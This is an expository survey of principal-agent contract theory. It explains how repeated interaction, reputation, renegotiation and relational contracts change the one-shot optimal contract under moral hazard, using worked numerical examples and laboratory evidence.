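# Reputation and repeated interaction in principal-agent contracting: how long-term incentives change the one-shot optimal contract

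## What does the best contract look like when principal and agent meet only once?

In a principal-agent relationship, a principal wants work done, and an agent does it and chooses how hard to work. Examples include employers and workers, clients and lawyers, patients and doctors, and boards and chief executives. The principal usually cannot observe the agent's effort, so she has to tie pay to the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

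Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such arrangements, took up the problem in its modern form in the 1970s. In its basic model, the principal and agent meet once. The principal offers a contract, the agent accepts or refuses, and an agent who accepts then works or slacks. The principal pays after the result arrives, and the two never deal with each other again. The one-shot contract is the best contract under those conditions. Few working relationships end there, since employees return to work, contractors hope for another job, and other clients hear how the last one went. Economists have therefore turned to longer relationships, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) surveys dynamic and relational contracts among the main lines of work since 2006. But it is hard to judge how the prospect of future dealings changes behavior without knowing what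 the parties would do if they met only once.

### Hidden effort and the two constraints

Any contract the principal offers has to satisfy two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by walking away and taking his outside option. The incentive constraint requires that the contract's pay lead the agent to choose, on his own, the effort the principal is counting on.

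In symbols, let s(x) be the agent's pay when the result is x, u his utility from money, c(e) his cost of effort e, and U the value of his outside option. The principal picks s and e to maximise E[x − s(x) | e], her expected value net of pay, subject to

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U (participation)

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′) for every other effort e′ (incentive)

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) analysed essentially this problem, building on work by James Mirrlees. If the principal could see effort, she could write the effort level into the contract and penalise anything less. Only the participation constraint would then remain, and she could reach the first-best solution. When effort is hidden, she generally has to settle for a second-best one.

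Hidden effort is sometimes harmless, though. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists three cases in which the parties still reach the first best. If luck plays no part, the result reveals the effort. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can in effect rent him the business for a fixed fee and let him keep the proceeds. And if slacking sometimes produces results that hard work never could, the principal can punish those results severely without hurting a diligent agent.

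Outside these cases, the best contract bases pay on results as if they were statistical evidence of the agent's effort. The principal pays more after results that are more likely under high effort than under low effort, and less after results that are more likely under low effort. Holmström points out that this is odd, because the principal designed the contract to make the agent work. She already knows that he did, so she learns nothing about him from a bad result. She still has to tie pay to results, because otherwise he would have no reason to work.

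By the same logic, a further signal is worth including in the contract if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what the result already reveals. In theft insurance, for example, if locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglars take, the householder should pay a fixed deductible after any burglary and the insurer should cover the rest, however large.

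### Risk against incentive

Pay that varies with results also varies with luck, and most people dislike that. A risk-averse agent will accept variable pay only if the principal makes the average high enough to compensate for the risk. A flat wage removes the risk but gives the agent no reason to work harder.

The standard way to put numbers on this trade-off is a linear contract, which pays a fixed sum β plus a share α of the result. Suppose the result is x = e + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that the agent has constant absolute risk aversion r, which means that his dislike of a given gamble does not depend on how rich he is. He then values the contract at its certainty equivalent, the sure sum he would take in exchange for it:

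αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ²

The last term is the risk premium, which rises with the square of the bonus rate α. The agent works until his marginal cost of effort equals the bonus rate, c′(e) = α. The risk-neutral principal expects (1 − α)e − β. Adding the two payoffs gives a joint surplus of e − c(e) − ½rα²σ². The fixed sum β cancels out because it only divides the surplus between them.

What remains is to choose α. A small increase in α raises effort at the rate 1/c″, and each extra unit of effort adds 1 − α to the surplus. The same increase adds rασ² to the cost of risk. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the best bonus rate:

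α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

The bonus should be weaker when the agent is more risk-averse (higher r) or the results are noisier (higher σ²). It should also be weaker when the marginal cost of effort rises more steeply (higher c″), because a bonus then induces little extra effort and mostly adds risk. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) let a unit of effort be worth B′ to the principal instead of 1, so B′ replaces the 1 in the numerator.

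If c(e) = e²/2, so that c″ = 1, and rσ² = 1, the best bonus rate is one half. The surplus is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if the principal could see effort. Paying the agent the full value of his work (α = 1) would raise effort to the first-best level, but the risk premium would cancel out the entire surplus. A flat wage also yields zero surplus, because the agent makes no effort.

Mirrlees had found that in this setting, with normal noise and one choice of effort, another contract does better than linear pay. The principal pays a flat wage unless the result falls below a very low cutoff, and then imposes a severe penalty. Very bad results are far more likely when the agent shirks, so the threat keeps him working, and the principal almost never has to penalize an agent who works. She can get as close as she likes to the first best by lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, but nobody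 writes contracts like this.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave a reason for linear pay. Real agents adjust their behavior as they see results. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is far short of a monthly target, or has already passed it, may hold sales back for the next month. Linear pay removes this incentive because the next sale earns the same whatever came before. In their model, the agent can change his effort continuously, and the best contract is linear. The result is fairly delicate because it depends on exponential utility, a monetary cost of effort, normal noise and continuous time together, as Edmans and Gabaix note in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*. The formula is probably more useful for judging which way the bonus should move than for computing it.

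The basic one-shot model also has trouble explaining why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom called this a puzzle in 1991 and offered an explanation based on jobs that involve several tasks, as most do, some of them hard to measure. A homeowner who pays a builder extra for finishing on time may find that the builder neglects the details. If those details matter enough, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder is risk-neutral.

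### An example in numbers

Risk makes incentives expensive, but they can also be expensive when the agent has no money to lose, even if he is risk-neutral.

Suppose both parties are risk-neutral. Effort costs the agent 4. Success is worth 20 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. The probability of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.3 without, and the agent's outside option is 0. Without effort, the work has an expected value of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and costs nothing, so the surplus is 6. Effort raises the expected value to 0.8 × 20 = 16 and costs 4, so the surplus rises to 12.

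Suppose the principal pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. The agent expects 0.8b − 4 if he works and 0.3b if he does not, so he works when 0.5b is at least 4. A bonus of 8 just induces effort. (At exactly 8 he is indifferent, and the usual convention is that he then does what the principal wants; a penny more would settle it.)

If the agent can pay up front, the principal can keep the whole surplus of 12. She charges him 2.4 and keeps the bonus at 8, which leaves him with 5.6 after a success and −2.4 after a failure. His expected pay is 4, which just covers his cost of effort.

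If the agent also has limited liability, his pay cannot fall below zero, so the principal can no longer charge him up front. Pay for success must still exceed pay for failure by 8, so the principal pays 8 for success and nothing for failure. The agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which leaves him 2.4 after the cost of effort. This is a rent, meaning an amount above what he would need in order to take the job. The principal gets 16 − 6.4 = 9.6. The rent is 2.4 because an idle agent would still succeed three times in ten and expect to earn 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and he will work only if working leaves him at least as well off.

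Here the rent only transfers money from the principal to the agent, but with a less valuable project it would destroy surplus. If success were worth 10, effort would add 5 to expected value at a cost of 4, so it would still be worthwhile. But the principal would have to pay 6.4 to gain 5, so she would rather pay nothing and accept a lower chance of success. With these probabilities, effort is efficient if success is worth at least 8, but the principal will pay for it only if success is worth at least 12.8.

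The example also assumes that the principal knows the agent's costs. In *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025) drop that assumption and study a seller who privately knows his marginal cost of production. They find that the best contract always combines features of the hidden-effort and hidden-cost problems, even when effort and production are technically separate.

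### When nobody can prove success

So far, a court could enforce the bonus because success was verifiable, meaning that either party could prove it to an outsider. But much of what matters at work is observable to both parties without being verifiable. For example, a client and a consultant may both know that the advice was poor, but neither could prove it to a judge.

Suppose no court can verify whether the project in the example succeeded. The principal promises 8 for a success, the agent works, and the project succeeds. Paying now would cost her 8 and bring her nothing, since the work is done and the two will never meet again. No court can make her pay, so she doesn't. The agent foresees this and will not spend 4 on effort for a bonus he does not expect to receive. A court would enforce a fixed wage, but he collects that whether he works or not. He therefore exerts no effort, and the surplus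 stays at 6.

| The single meeting | Pay after failure | Pay after success | Effort | Agent's net gain | Principal's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success verifiable, pay can be negative | −2.4 | 5.6 | Yes | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Success verifiable, pay at least zero | 0 | 8 | Yes | 2.4 | 9.6 | 12 |
| Success observable only | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 6 | 6 |

When pay cannot fall below zero, the lack of a court to enforce the contract leaves the principal worse off by 3.6 and the agent by 2.4. The principal would bind herself to pay if she could.

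Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, tested whether people behave this way in a laboratory experiment with 754 students in Cologne, each of whom played once. Effort cost the agent 4 and raised the chance of a high return for the principal from zero to five in six. The pairs bargained over their own contracts. When effort was hidden but pay could depend on the return, 60.9% of pairs ended with high effort. When only the principal learned the return, so that pay had to be flat, the figure was 6.4%. When pay was flat but the contract could specify effort, 70.2% of pairs chose high effort, so flat pay alone does not explain the 6.4% figure.

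This strongly supports the basic model, with two qualifications. First, agents in the flat-pay condition never learned the return, which is harsher than if both sides had seen it, and principals had no success bonus to promise. The experiment therefore shows what happens without pay for results, but it does not directly test whether agents would disbelieve a promised bonus. Second, talking mattered more than the theory predicts. When pairs could exchange free-form messages, high effort under flat pay rose from 6.4% to 39.6%. Hoppe and Schmitz found that messages led pairs to agree on higher wages, and they suggest that agents who had promised to work felt guilty about breaking their word. Some people keep promises with no future at stake, so the prediction of zero effort is too pessimistic for them, though most agents under flat pay still did not work.

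### Adding a future

Economists weigh later payoffs against present ones using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ today. The factor reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. Someone who values next year's money at 0.95 of this year's, and who thinks the relationship has a 0.9 chance of lasting until then, has a δ of about 0.86. A party's continuation value is the discounted value of everything it expects from the next period on. For a steady payoff of v per period, this is δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ). An agent who expected to earn the rent of 2.4 in every future period would value that prospect at 2.4 if δ were 0.5, and at 21.6 if δ were 0.9. In the one-shot contract, the agent's continuation value is zero because there are no future periods.

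The prospect of a future can change the one-shot contract in three ways. First, if courts can enforce a longer contract, the parties can sign one in which a good result today raises pay in later years as well as now. Second, if courts cannot enforce a promise, a party that values future dealings still has a reason to keep it, and agreements that rely on this are called relational contracts. Third, later employers, clients or the principals of his rivals may learn from the agent's results how able or reliable he is and treat him accordingly, whatever his current contract pays.

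## Does a long relationship change the contract if courts can enforce it?

If courts can verify every result and will enforce a contract of any length, the principal does at least as well per period as she would in a single meeting, because she can repeat the one-shot contract. She may do better because a long run of results is better evidence of effort than one result, and because she can reward or punish the agent next year for what happens now.

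### Judging a long record

In the running example, an agent who works still fails one time in five, so a single failure is weak evidence of slacking. Over 100 periods, a diligent agent averages 80 successes with a standard deviation of 4, while an idle one averages 30. A principal who waits to see the total can tell them apart almost perfectly.

In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) built a scheme on this idea. His agent is risk-averse and his principal is not, so the ideal arrangement combines a flat wage with high effort, which no one-shot contract can deliver. The principal pays the flat wage for R periods and then counts the successes. The agent passes the review with at least Ra − B successes, where a is the probability of success under proper effort and B is a margin for bad luck. An agent who passes starts a new review phase, with the count reset to zero.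 An agent who fails works under the ordinary one-shot contract for a while, which is worse for both parties, and then starts a new review phase.

The margin B has to grow with R, but more slowly than R. Radner makes it proportional to R raised to a power between ½ and 1. Bad luck typically moves the number of successes by an amount proportional to √R, which grows more slowly than the margin, so a diligent agent's chance of failing a review shrinks toward zero as reviews get longer. The margin also shrinks as a share of R, so the agent can slack in a smaller share of periods without expecting to fail. For illustration, a margin of three standard deviations in the running example sets the quota at 68 successes out of 100, or 7,880 out of 10,000. Each idle period lowers the expected number of successes by 0.5, so the agent can expect to miss the quota if he slacks in more than 24 of the 100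 periods, or more than 240 of the 10,000.

Long reviews work only if people are patient, since an impatient agent cares little about a penalty that starts in period 10,001. Radner proves that if both parties' discount factors are close enough to 1, review schemes can bring them as close as they like to an efficient outcome that both prefer to the one-shot contract. In *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981), he had shown something similar for a relationship with a known but distant end, assuming that neither party cheats for a very small gain. His 1985 schemes do not need a court, because the agent stops cooperating if the principal departs from the agreed wage. A court makes the arrangement simpler, since the principal can bind herself to the review.

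In *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, Rubinstein and Yaari (1983) used similar reasoning to explain no-claims discounts. The insurer is the principal, and the policyholder is the agent, who decides how much care to take of his property. Winter (2023) notes in a survey of insurance under moral hazard that, in its most general form, this is the same problem as hidden effort at work. In Rubinstein and Yaari's model, the insurer covers every loss in full, so a policyholder who buys insurance only once takes no care. When he buys it every year, the insurer can compare his average claim so far with the average for a careful owner. If his average is higher by more than a set margin, the insurer charges him a penalty premium the next year.

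This margin has to shrink over time, but slowly. A fixed margin would let an owner be slightly careless forever without paying the penalty premium, while with no margin, ordinary bad luck would keep pushing even a careful owner over the line forever. Rubinstein and Yaari set the margin after t years a little above √(2σ² log log t / t), where σ² is the variance of a careful owner's yearly claims. A careful owner then pays the penalty premium only a finite number of times, and a careless one gains nothing in the long run. The parties reach the first best exactly, without the drastic penalties of Mirrlees's scheme. But Rubinstein and Yaari assume that both sides care only about long-run averages, equivalent to δ = 1, and that the insurer never departs from its announced rule.

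Both schemes have practical weaknesses. Under Radner's, an agent who has met his quota early can slack off until the review, and one who can no longer meet it has no reason to try, much like a salesperson with a monthly target. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer when the shortfall is larger. Review schemes also need results that the agent cannot conceal, since otherwise his record can improve without any change in his behavior. *Moral hazard, insurance claims, and repeated insurance contracts* (2010) attributes a good part of a fall in recorded accidents in Ontario to drivers' stronger incentive to hide them when premiums depended on past claims.

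### Why pay should depend on past results

Radner doubts that his review schemes are the best available for any given δ. In 1985, William Rogerson instead looked for the best contract in a model with just two periods and a risk-averse agent. He found that this contract has what economists call memory, meaning that pay in the second period depends on the result of the first, even when that result has no bearing on the second period's work.

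The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* set out the condition behind this result. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral and the agent neither saves nor borrows. Let wᵢ be the agent's first-period pay after result i, and wᵢⱼ his second-period pay if result j follows. Let pⱼ be the probability of j given his second-period effort, and ignore discounting.

Now consider a small change to the contract. After first result i, the principal gives the agent ε less utility now and ε more utility in the second period, whatever the second result turns out to be. His total utility after result i stays the same, so he works as hard as before in the first period. The differences between good and bad second results also stay the same, so he works as hard as before in the second. All that can change is the cost to the principal. One more dollar gives the agent u′(w) of extra utility, so one more unit of utility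 costs her 1/u′(w) dollars. The change therefore saves her ε/u′(wᵢ) now and costs her ε times the average of 1/u′(wᵢⱼ) later. If those amounts differed, she could save money by making the change or its reverse. In the best contract they must be equal:

1/u′(wᵢ) = Σⱼ pⱼ · 1/u′(wᵢⱼ)

Suppose second-period pay did not depend on the first result. The right-hand side would then be the same after every first result, so the left-hand side would be too, and first-period pay would be flat. The agent would have no reason to work in the first period. A contract that gets him to work in both periods at the lowest cost must therefore have memory.

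With logarithmic utility, 1/u′(w) equals w, so the condition makes pay today equal to average pay tomorrow. A success then brings a raise that the agent can expect to keep, instead of a one-off bonus. Spreading the reward is cheaper for the principal because a risk-averse agent prefers two modest increases to one large one.

The agent would like to save under this contract. Suppose he earns 100 now and will earn either 150 or 50 in the next period, with equal probability, which satisfies the condition for logarithmic utility. Spending one more dollar now adds 1/100, or 0.01, to his utility. Saving it adds either 1/150 or 1/50, an average of about 0.013, so he gains by saving. The same holds for any risk-averse agent, because the average of the reciprocals of several positive numbers is never smaller than the reciprocal of their average. But savings would protect him from a bad second result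 and weaken his reason to work. The principal therefore has to prevent him from saving, or at least see what he saves.

### When short contracts do as well

Rogerson's result concerns how much the agent spends in each period and does not imply that the parties need a long contract. If the principal can observe the agent's savings, the agent can save part of a bonus for success and spend it the next year. His spending then depends on the past even though his pay does not. *Dynamic Moral Hazard* shows that a series of one-period contracts can reproduce the long contract in this case.

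James Malcomson and Frans Spinnewyn argued in 1988 that a long contract beats a series of short ones only if it commits one of the parties, in some circumstances, to accept less later than a fresh short contract would give. Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, gave four conditions under which the parties need no such commitment:

- The contract can use all the information that both parties see.
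- The agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal.
- Whenever the parties could write a new contract, they both know the technology and each other's preferences.
- At every date, giving the agent less leaves more for the principal.

The third condition fails if the agent knows that the job is easy and the principal can learn this only from the agent's results. It also fails if an action has consequences for years, since the agent knows what he did and the principal does not.

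In Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 model, the same linear pay rule is best throughout the contract. A good or bad month changes how much the agent has earned but not his attitude to risk, so the best incentives for the next month stay the same.

### A two-period example

The fourth condition fails under limited liability. In the running example, the one-shot contract with limited liability gives the agent 2.4 and the principal 9.6. To push the agent's payoff down to zero, the principal has to drop the bonus, but then he stops working and she gets only 6. Because this lowers her own payoff too, she would never do it in a single meeting. Over two periods, threatening to do it can gain her more than she loses by it.

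Suppose the parties do the same job twice, without discounting. If the principal repeats the one-shot contract, she gets 2 × 9.6 = 19.2 and the agent gets 2 × 2.4 = 4.8.

She can do better by offering the second-period bonus of 8, with its rent of 2.4, only after a first-period success. After a failure, she keeps the agent on for the second period without a bonus. A first success is now worth the first bonus b plus the later rent of 2.4. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.5, so the agent works in the first period if

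0.5 × (b + 2.4) ≥ 4

A first-period bonus of 5.6 is enough, instead of 8. In the first period the principal expects 16 − 0.8 × 5.6 = 11.52. In the second period she gets 9.6 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, or 8.88 on average. Her expected total is 20.4.

The principal gains 1.2 and the agent loses 2.4. The surplus falls from 24 to 22.8 because the second period's work is worth 6 after a failure, instead of a possible 12. If the project ended after a failure, the principal's total would fall by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, back to 19.2, which would erase her gain.

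After a first-period failure, the contract gives the principal 6 and the agent nothing. If they replaced it with the one-shot contract, she would get 9.6 and he would get 2.4. Both therefore want to switch, and a court will enforce the new contract as readily as the old one. An agent who foresees this knows that he will collect the second-period rent whether he succeeds or fails in the first period. His only remaining incentive to work in the first period is the bonus of 5.6. Effort raises his expected bonus by 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.8 but costs him 4, so he slacks.

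| Two periods, no discounting | First bonus | Second bonus after a failure | Principal's total | Agent's total | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot contract repeated | 8 | 8 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 24 |
| Contract with memory, kept to | 5.6 | 0 | 20.4 | 2.4 | 22.8 |
| Contract with memory, renegotiated after a failure | 5.6 | 8 | 13.92 | 4.08 | 18 |

A principal who knows she will agree to renegotiate after a failure does best to offer a first bonus of 8 from the start, which brings her payoff back to 19.2. Renegotiation helps both parties once the failure has happened, but the prospect of it eliminates the principal's whole gain.

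### What survives renegotiation

In *Repeated Moral Hazard and Contracts with Memory*, Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2012) studied the general version of this problem, with a risk-neutral agent who has no wealth and can choose any level of effort, not just high or low. If the principal can commit, she induces more effort in the second period than the one-shot level after a success, and less after a failure. The agent's rent rises with his effort, so the prospect of a higher or lower rent in the second period motivates him in the first. Success in the first period therefore makes success in the second more likely, although nothing in the technology links the two periods.

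Renegotiation removes only the punishment for failure, not the reward for success. After a failure, the principal goes back to the one-shot effort level, which is best for her from then on. After a success, she would like to cut the generous bonus she promised, but the agent can refuse and hold her to the contract. Because the reward remains, first-period incentives still cost less than in a single meeting. In the running example there is no saving, because there are only two effort levels and the principal cannot buy extra effort after a success.

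Ohlendorf and Schmitz also found that a principal may prefer a worse project. Suppose effort e costs the agent e²/2 and succeeds with probability e, and continuing into the second period costs the principal 0.12. If success is worth R, the most she can earn from one period of work, before paying to continue, is R²/4. With R = 0.70 she can earn 0.1225, which is more than 0.12, so she will be tempted to continue after a failure, and the agent knows it. With R = 0.68 she can earn only 0.1156, so she will stop after a failure, and the agent works harder in the first period to avoid that. Her expected total profit is about 0.157 from the worse project and 0.147 from the better one. If starting either project cost 0.15, she would fund only the worse one. By the same logic, an employer might reject an applicant as overqualified because she could not credibly threaten to let him go.

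When the agent is risk-averse, renegotiation can weaken incentives even within a single project, if the results arrive long after the work. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1988) studies this case. Once the agent has done the work, variable pay only exposes him to risk, so both parties would gain by replacing it with a safe sum. But an agent who expects a safe sum will not work. In the model, the agent therefore works only some of the time. Because the principal cannot be sure that he worked, she will not insure him fully. She lets him choose between safe pay and riskier pay with a higher average, and an agent who worked chooses the riskier pay. Fudenberg and Tirole suggest, only as a casual impression, that this could be one reason executives often have some say in how risky their pay is.

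### A laboratory test

Nieken and Schmitz (2012) tested whether contracts with memory work on real people. They recruited 358 students in Cologne and paired each principal with one agent, at random and anonymously, for a single two-period relationship. In each period the agent could pay 20 to guarantee a success; otherwise he succeeded half the time. A success was worth 70 to the principal.

Before the first period, the principal chose one of eight contracts. Four had no memory and paid the agent 25, 30, 35 or 40 for each success. The other four paid 50, 60, 70 or 80 if both periods ended in success, and nothing otherwise.

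Without memory, the agent works only if the bonus is at least 40, because effort costs him 20 and raises his chance of earning the bonus from one half to one. The principal pays the bonus in both periods and earns 140 − 80 = 60. With memory, she pays z only if both periods succeed. An agent who works in both periods gets z − 40 after the cost of effort. If he slacks in the first period, he still has an even chance of success, after which he would work in the second and get z − 20. He therefore works from the start if z − 40 ≥ (z − 20)/2, or z ≥ 60. The principal then pays 60 instead of 80, and her profit rises to 80.

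| Contract | Pairs | Predicted profit | Average profit | Agents who worked in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for each success | 13 | 60 | 46.2 | 46% |
| 50 for two successes | 36 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 28% |
| 60 for two successes | 22 | 80 | 71.8 | 73% |
| 70 for two successes | 40 | 70 | 68.3 | 95% |
| 80 for two successes | 25 | 60 | 56.4 | 84% |

The agents responded much as the theory predicts. Under the contracts with memory, 77 of the 98 agents who succeeded in the first period worked in the second, compared with only 2 of the 25 who failed. Most principals (69%) chose some contract with memory, but only 12% chose the one that paid 60 for two successes, which earned principals the most on average. The most popular offer was 70, and many principals explained that half of the 140 from two successes was a fair share. Offering more reduced their earnings only a little, because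 the higher pay also persuaded more agents to work.

The experiment is good evidence that linking pay across periods motivates people, although some contracts had few takers. It does not show whether principals would carry out a threat that hurts them, because they could not change the contract after a failure and had little reason to want to. Inducing effort in the last period alone would have cost them 40 and left them 30, while an idle agent with no bonus would have earned them 35 on average. In the running example, the principal gains 3.6 by giving in. The choice of contracts also made memory look somewhat better than it would have otherwise, because the lowest bonus on offer was 25. A principal free to pay nothing could have expected 70 from an idle agent, which is more than the best contract without memory would earn but still less than 80.

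### Promised utility

A contract that depends on every past result soon becomes unmanageable as periods are added, because twenty periods of success or failure have more than a million possible histories. Theorists instead track one number, the agent's promised utility, which is the utility he expects from the rest of the contract. In the two-period example, promised utility at the start of the second period is 2.4 after a success and 0 after a failure, and the principal needs to know nothing else about the past. Each result raises or lowers promised utility, and the size of the change gives the agent his incentive.

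Yuliy Sannikov used this method in 2008 to solve a model in continuous time with no fixed end. The agent's promised utility rises and falls with noisy results until it reaches a level at which he retires or quits, or the principal replaces or promotes him.

Bovo, De Angelis and Villeneuve (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Contracting Problem with Limited Liability and Finite Horizon*, applied the method to a job with a deadline. Their only change to Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 model was to require that final pay not be negative, so promised utility cannot fall below zero either. If it reaches zero, the principal has nothing left to take away, and the agent stops working before the contract ends.

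That risk is greatest early on, when the most time is left for a run of bad luck. The principal therefore starts with weak incentives and strengthens them as the deadline approaches, and the bonus rate reaches Holmstrom and Milgrom's constant rate only at the end. She also promises the agent more at the start than he would need to take the job, as a buffer against early losses, and this premium is larger in longer contracts.

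## How can the threat of losing future work sustain effort?

When no court can verify success, an agent who will never see the principal again has no reason to work. If the job continues, the principal can threaten to stop employing him, and she can do so without going to court. How well this threat works depends on how much he would lose.

### The no-shirking condition

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out the wage at which an agent would rather keep his job than shirk. Their model runs in continuous time, but the logic is easier to follow in separate periods. In each period the principal pays a fixed wage w, which a court will enforce, and the agent either works at a cost of c or shirks. The principal catches a shirker with probability q and never mistakes a diligent agent for one. If she catches the agent shirking, she dismisses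 him, and he earns his outside pay u in every later period.

Game theorists call the principal and agent's interaction over many periods a repeated game, and the interaction within each period the stage game. The principal follows a trigger strategy, cooperating until she sees a breach and then stopping for good.

If the agent always works, the job is worth V = (w − c)/(1 − δ) to him. Life outside is worth U = u/(1 − δ). Shirking once saves him c now, but with probability q it costs him V − U from the next period on. He therefore works if

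δq(V − U) ≥ c

or, substituting for V and U,

w ≥ u + c + c(1 − δ)/(δq)

This is the no-shirking condition. The first two terms compensate the agent for the outside pay he gives up and for his effort. The third is a rent, which the principal pays so that the agent would be worse off losing the job. The rent must be larger when the agent dislikes effort more, is less patient, or is less likely to be caught shirking.

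In the running example, effort costs 4 and outside pay is 0. Suppose the principal catches a shirker half the time. If δ is 0.9, the rent is 4 × 0.1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.89, and the wage is 4.89. The principal keeps 16 − 4.89 = 11.11 per period. Under the one-shot contract with limited liability, she kept only 9.6, even though a court could verify success. She does better now because the agent, who still has no money to forfeit, can lose his job.

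If δ is 0.5, the rent is 8 and the wage is 12. Effort adds only 10 to expected output, so it is not worth paying for. The threat of dismissal is worth using only if δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

The principal could make the agent pay for such a good job by having him post a bond that he forfeits if she catches him shirking. But Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that he may not have the money, and that she would be tempted to accuse him falsely and keep the bond. Low starting pay with large raises later has the same weakness, since she could dismiss him just before the raises arrive. An employer who cares about her own reputation might resist the temptation, but job applicants often cannot tell which past dismissals were fair. If the agent trusts her, she can motivate him with bonuses instead of the threat of dismissal.

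The threat must also be believable, and in this model it is because the principal can hire an identical replacement at no cost. When the principal and agent are worth more to each other than to anyone else, both would gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, much as both gained by renegotiating after a failure in the two-period contract. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 2023) describes a solution that Eric van Damme found in 1989. After a breach, the parties keep cooperating efficiently, but on terms that give all the future gains to the party who kept the agreement, so neither can propose a change that helps both.

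So far, a dismissed agent never finds another job like the one he lost. Suppose instead that in each period out of work he finds one for the next period with probability a. The rent then has to be at least

c[(1 − δ)/δ + a]/q

When δ is 0.9 and the worker has an even chance of finding a new job each period, the rent rises from 0.89 to 4.89. If that chance, a, is above about 0.64, the wage needed to motivate the worker exceeds 10 and the principal stops trying to induce effort. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's market, each firm tries to pay more than the others, which raises wages and reduces hiring until the wait for a new job is long enough to deter shirking. The unemployed would work for less, but no firm would believe that they would work hard at that wage.

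### Which outcome will the parties reach?

Patience can sustain effort, but it can also sustain many other outcomes. In the 1970s, James Friedman proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-shot game. They cooperate until someone deviates and then play that equilibrium forever. In the running example, the one-shot equilibrium without verifiable results gives the principal 6 and the agent nothing, so any wage between 4 and 10 can support effort in every period if both are patient enough. They could also settle on effort every other period, with an average surplus of 9 instead of 12, or on no effort at all, which is an equilibrium however patient they are.

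Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended the range further in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showing that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each more than the minimum the other could force on them. With three or more players, this requires an extra condition that most games meet. After a deviation, the players punish the offender as harshly as they can for a limited time, and anyone who fails to carry out the punishment is punished next. If the agent in the running example could leave for good and nobody could replace him, he could hold the principal's payoff to zero, so a wage of almost 16 would be possible.

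Such results are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic idea before anyone published it. They show what patient people could do but don't predict what people will do. Fudenberg and Maskin conceded in 1993 that "the theory does not make sharp predictions", a remark Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote in their survey of laboratory experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*.

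Those experiments mostly use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Payoffs can be scaled so that each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the cooperator loses ℓ. After each round, the computer continues the game with the same partner with probability δ and otherwise ends it, so δ serves as the discount factor. A player whose partner uses a trigger strategy gets 1/(1 − δ) by always cooperating and 1 + g by defecting at once. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium if δ is at least g/(1 + g).

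Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. The table gives their estimates of first-round cooperation when g and ℓ are both 0.5. At these values, cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least one third.

| Games played, including this one | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

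The prospect of future interaction matters a great deal, but people have to learn that it does. Experiments in the 1970s and early 1980s found that it had only weak effects, probably because each person played only one repeated game under each set of conditions.

People also seem to cooperate for the reason the theory gives, to protect future gains, rather than out of generosity. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens in which people could make their choice depend on whether the round was the last, and they cooperated less when it was. In another experiment, people who gave more money away in a separate task were no more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

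The theory predicts the level of cooperation less well. By the fifteenth game, 53% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17% when it could not. Rates also varied widely among the cases where cooperation could be an equilibrium. With δ at 0.875 and both g and ℓ at one third, 86% cooperated in the seventh game, but almost nobody did with δ at 0.75, g at 1 and ℓ at 8.

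The loss ℓ explains much of this gap. It does not appear in the equilibrium condition, since a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate has no reason to worry about it. Real players are not certain. Suppose a player thinks that the partner will use a trigger strategy with probability p and will otherwise always defect. Using a trigger strategy is then at least as good as always defecting if

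p ≥ (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)]

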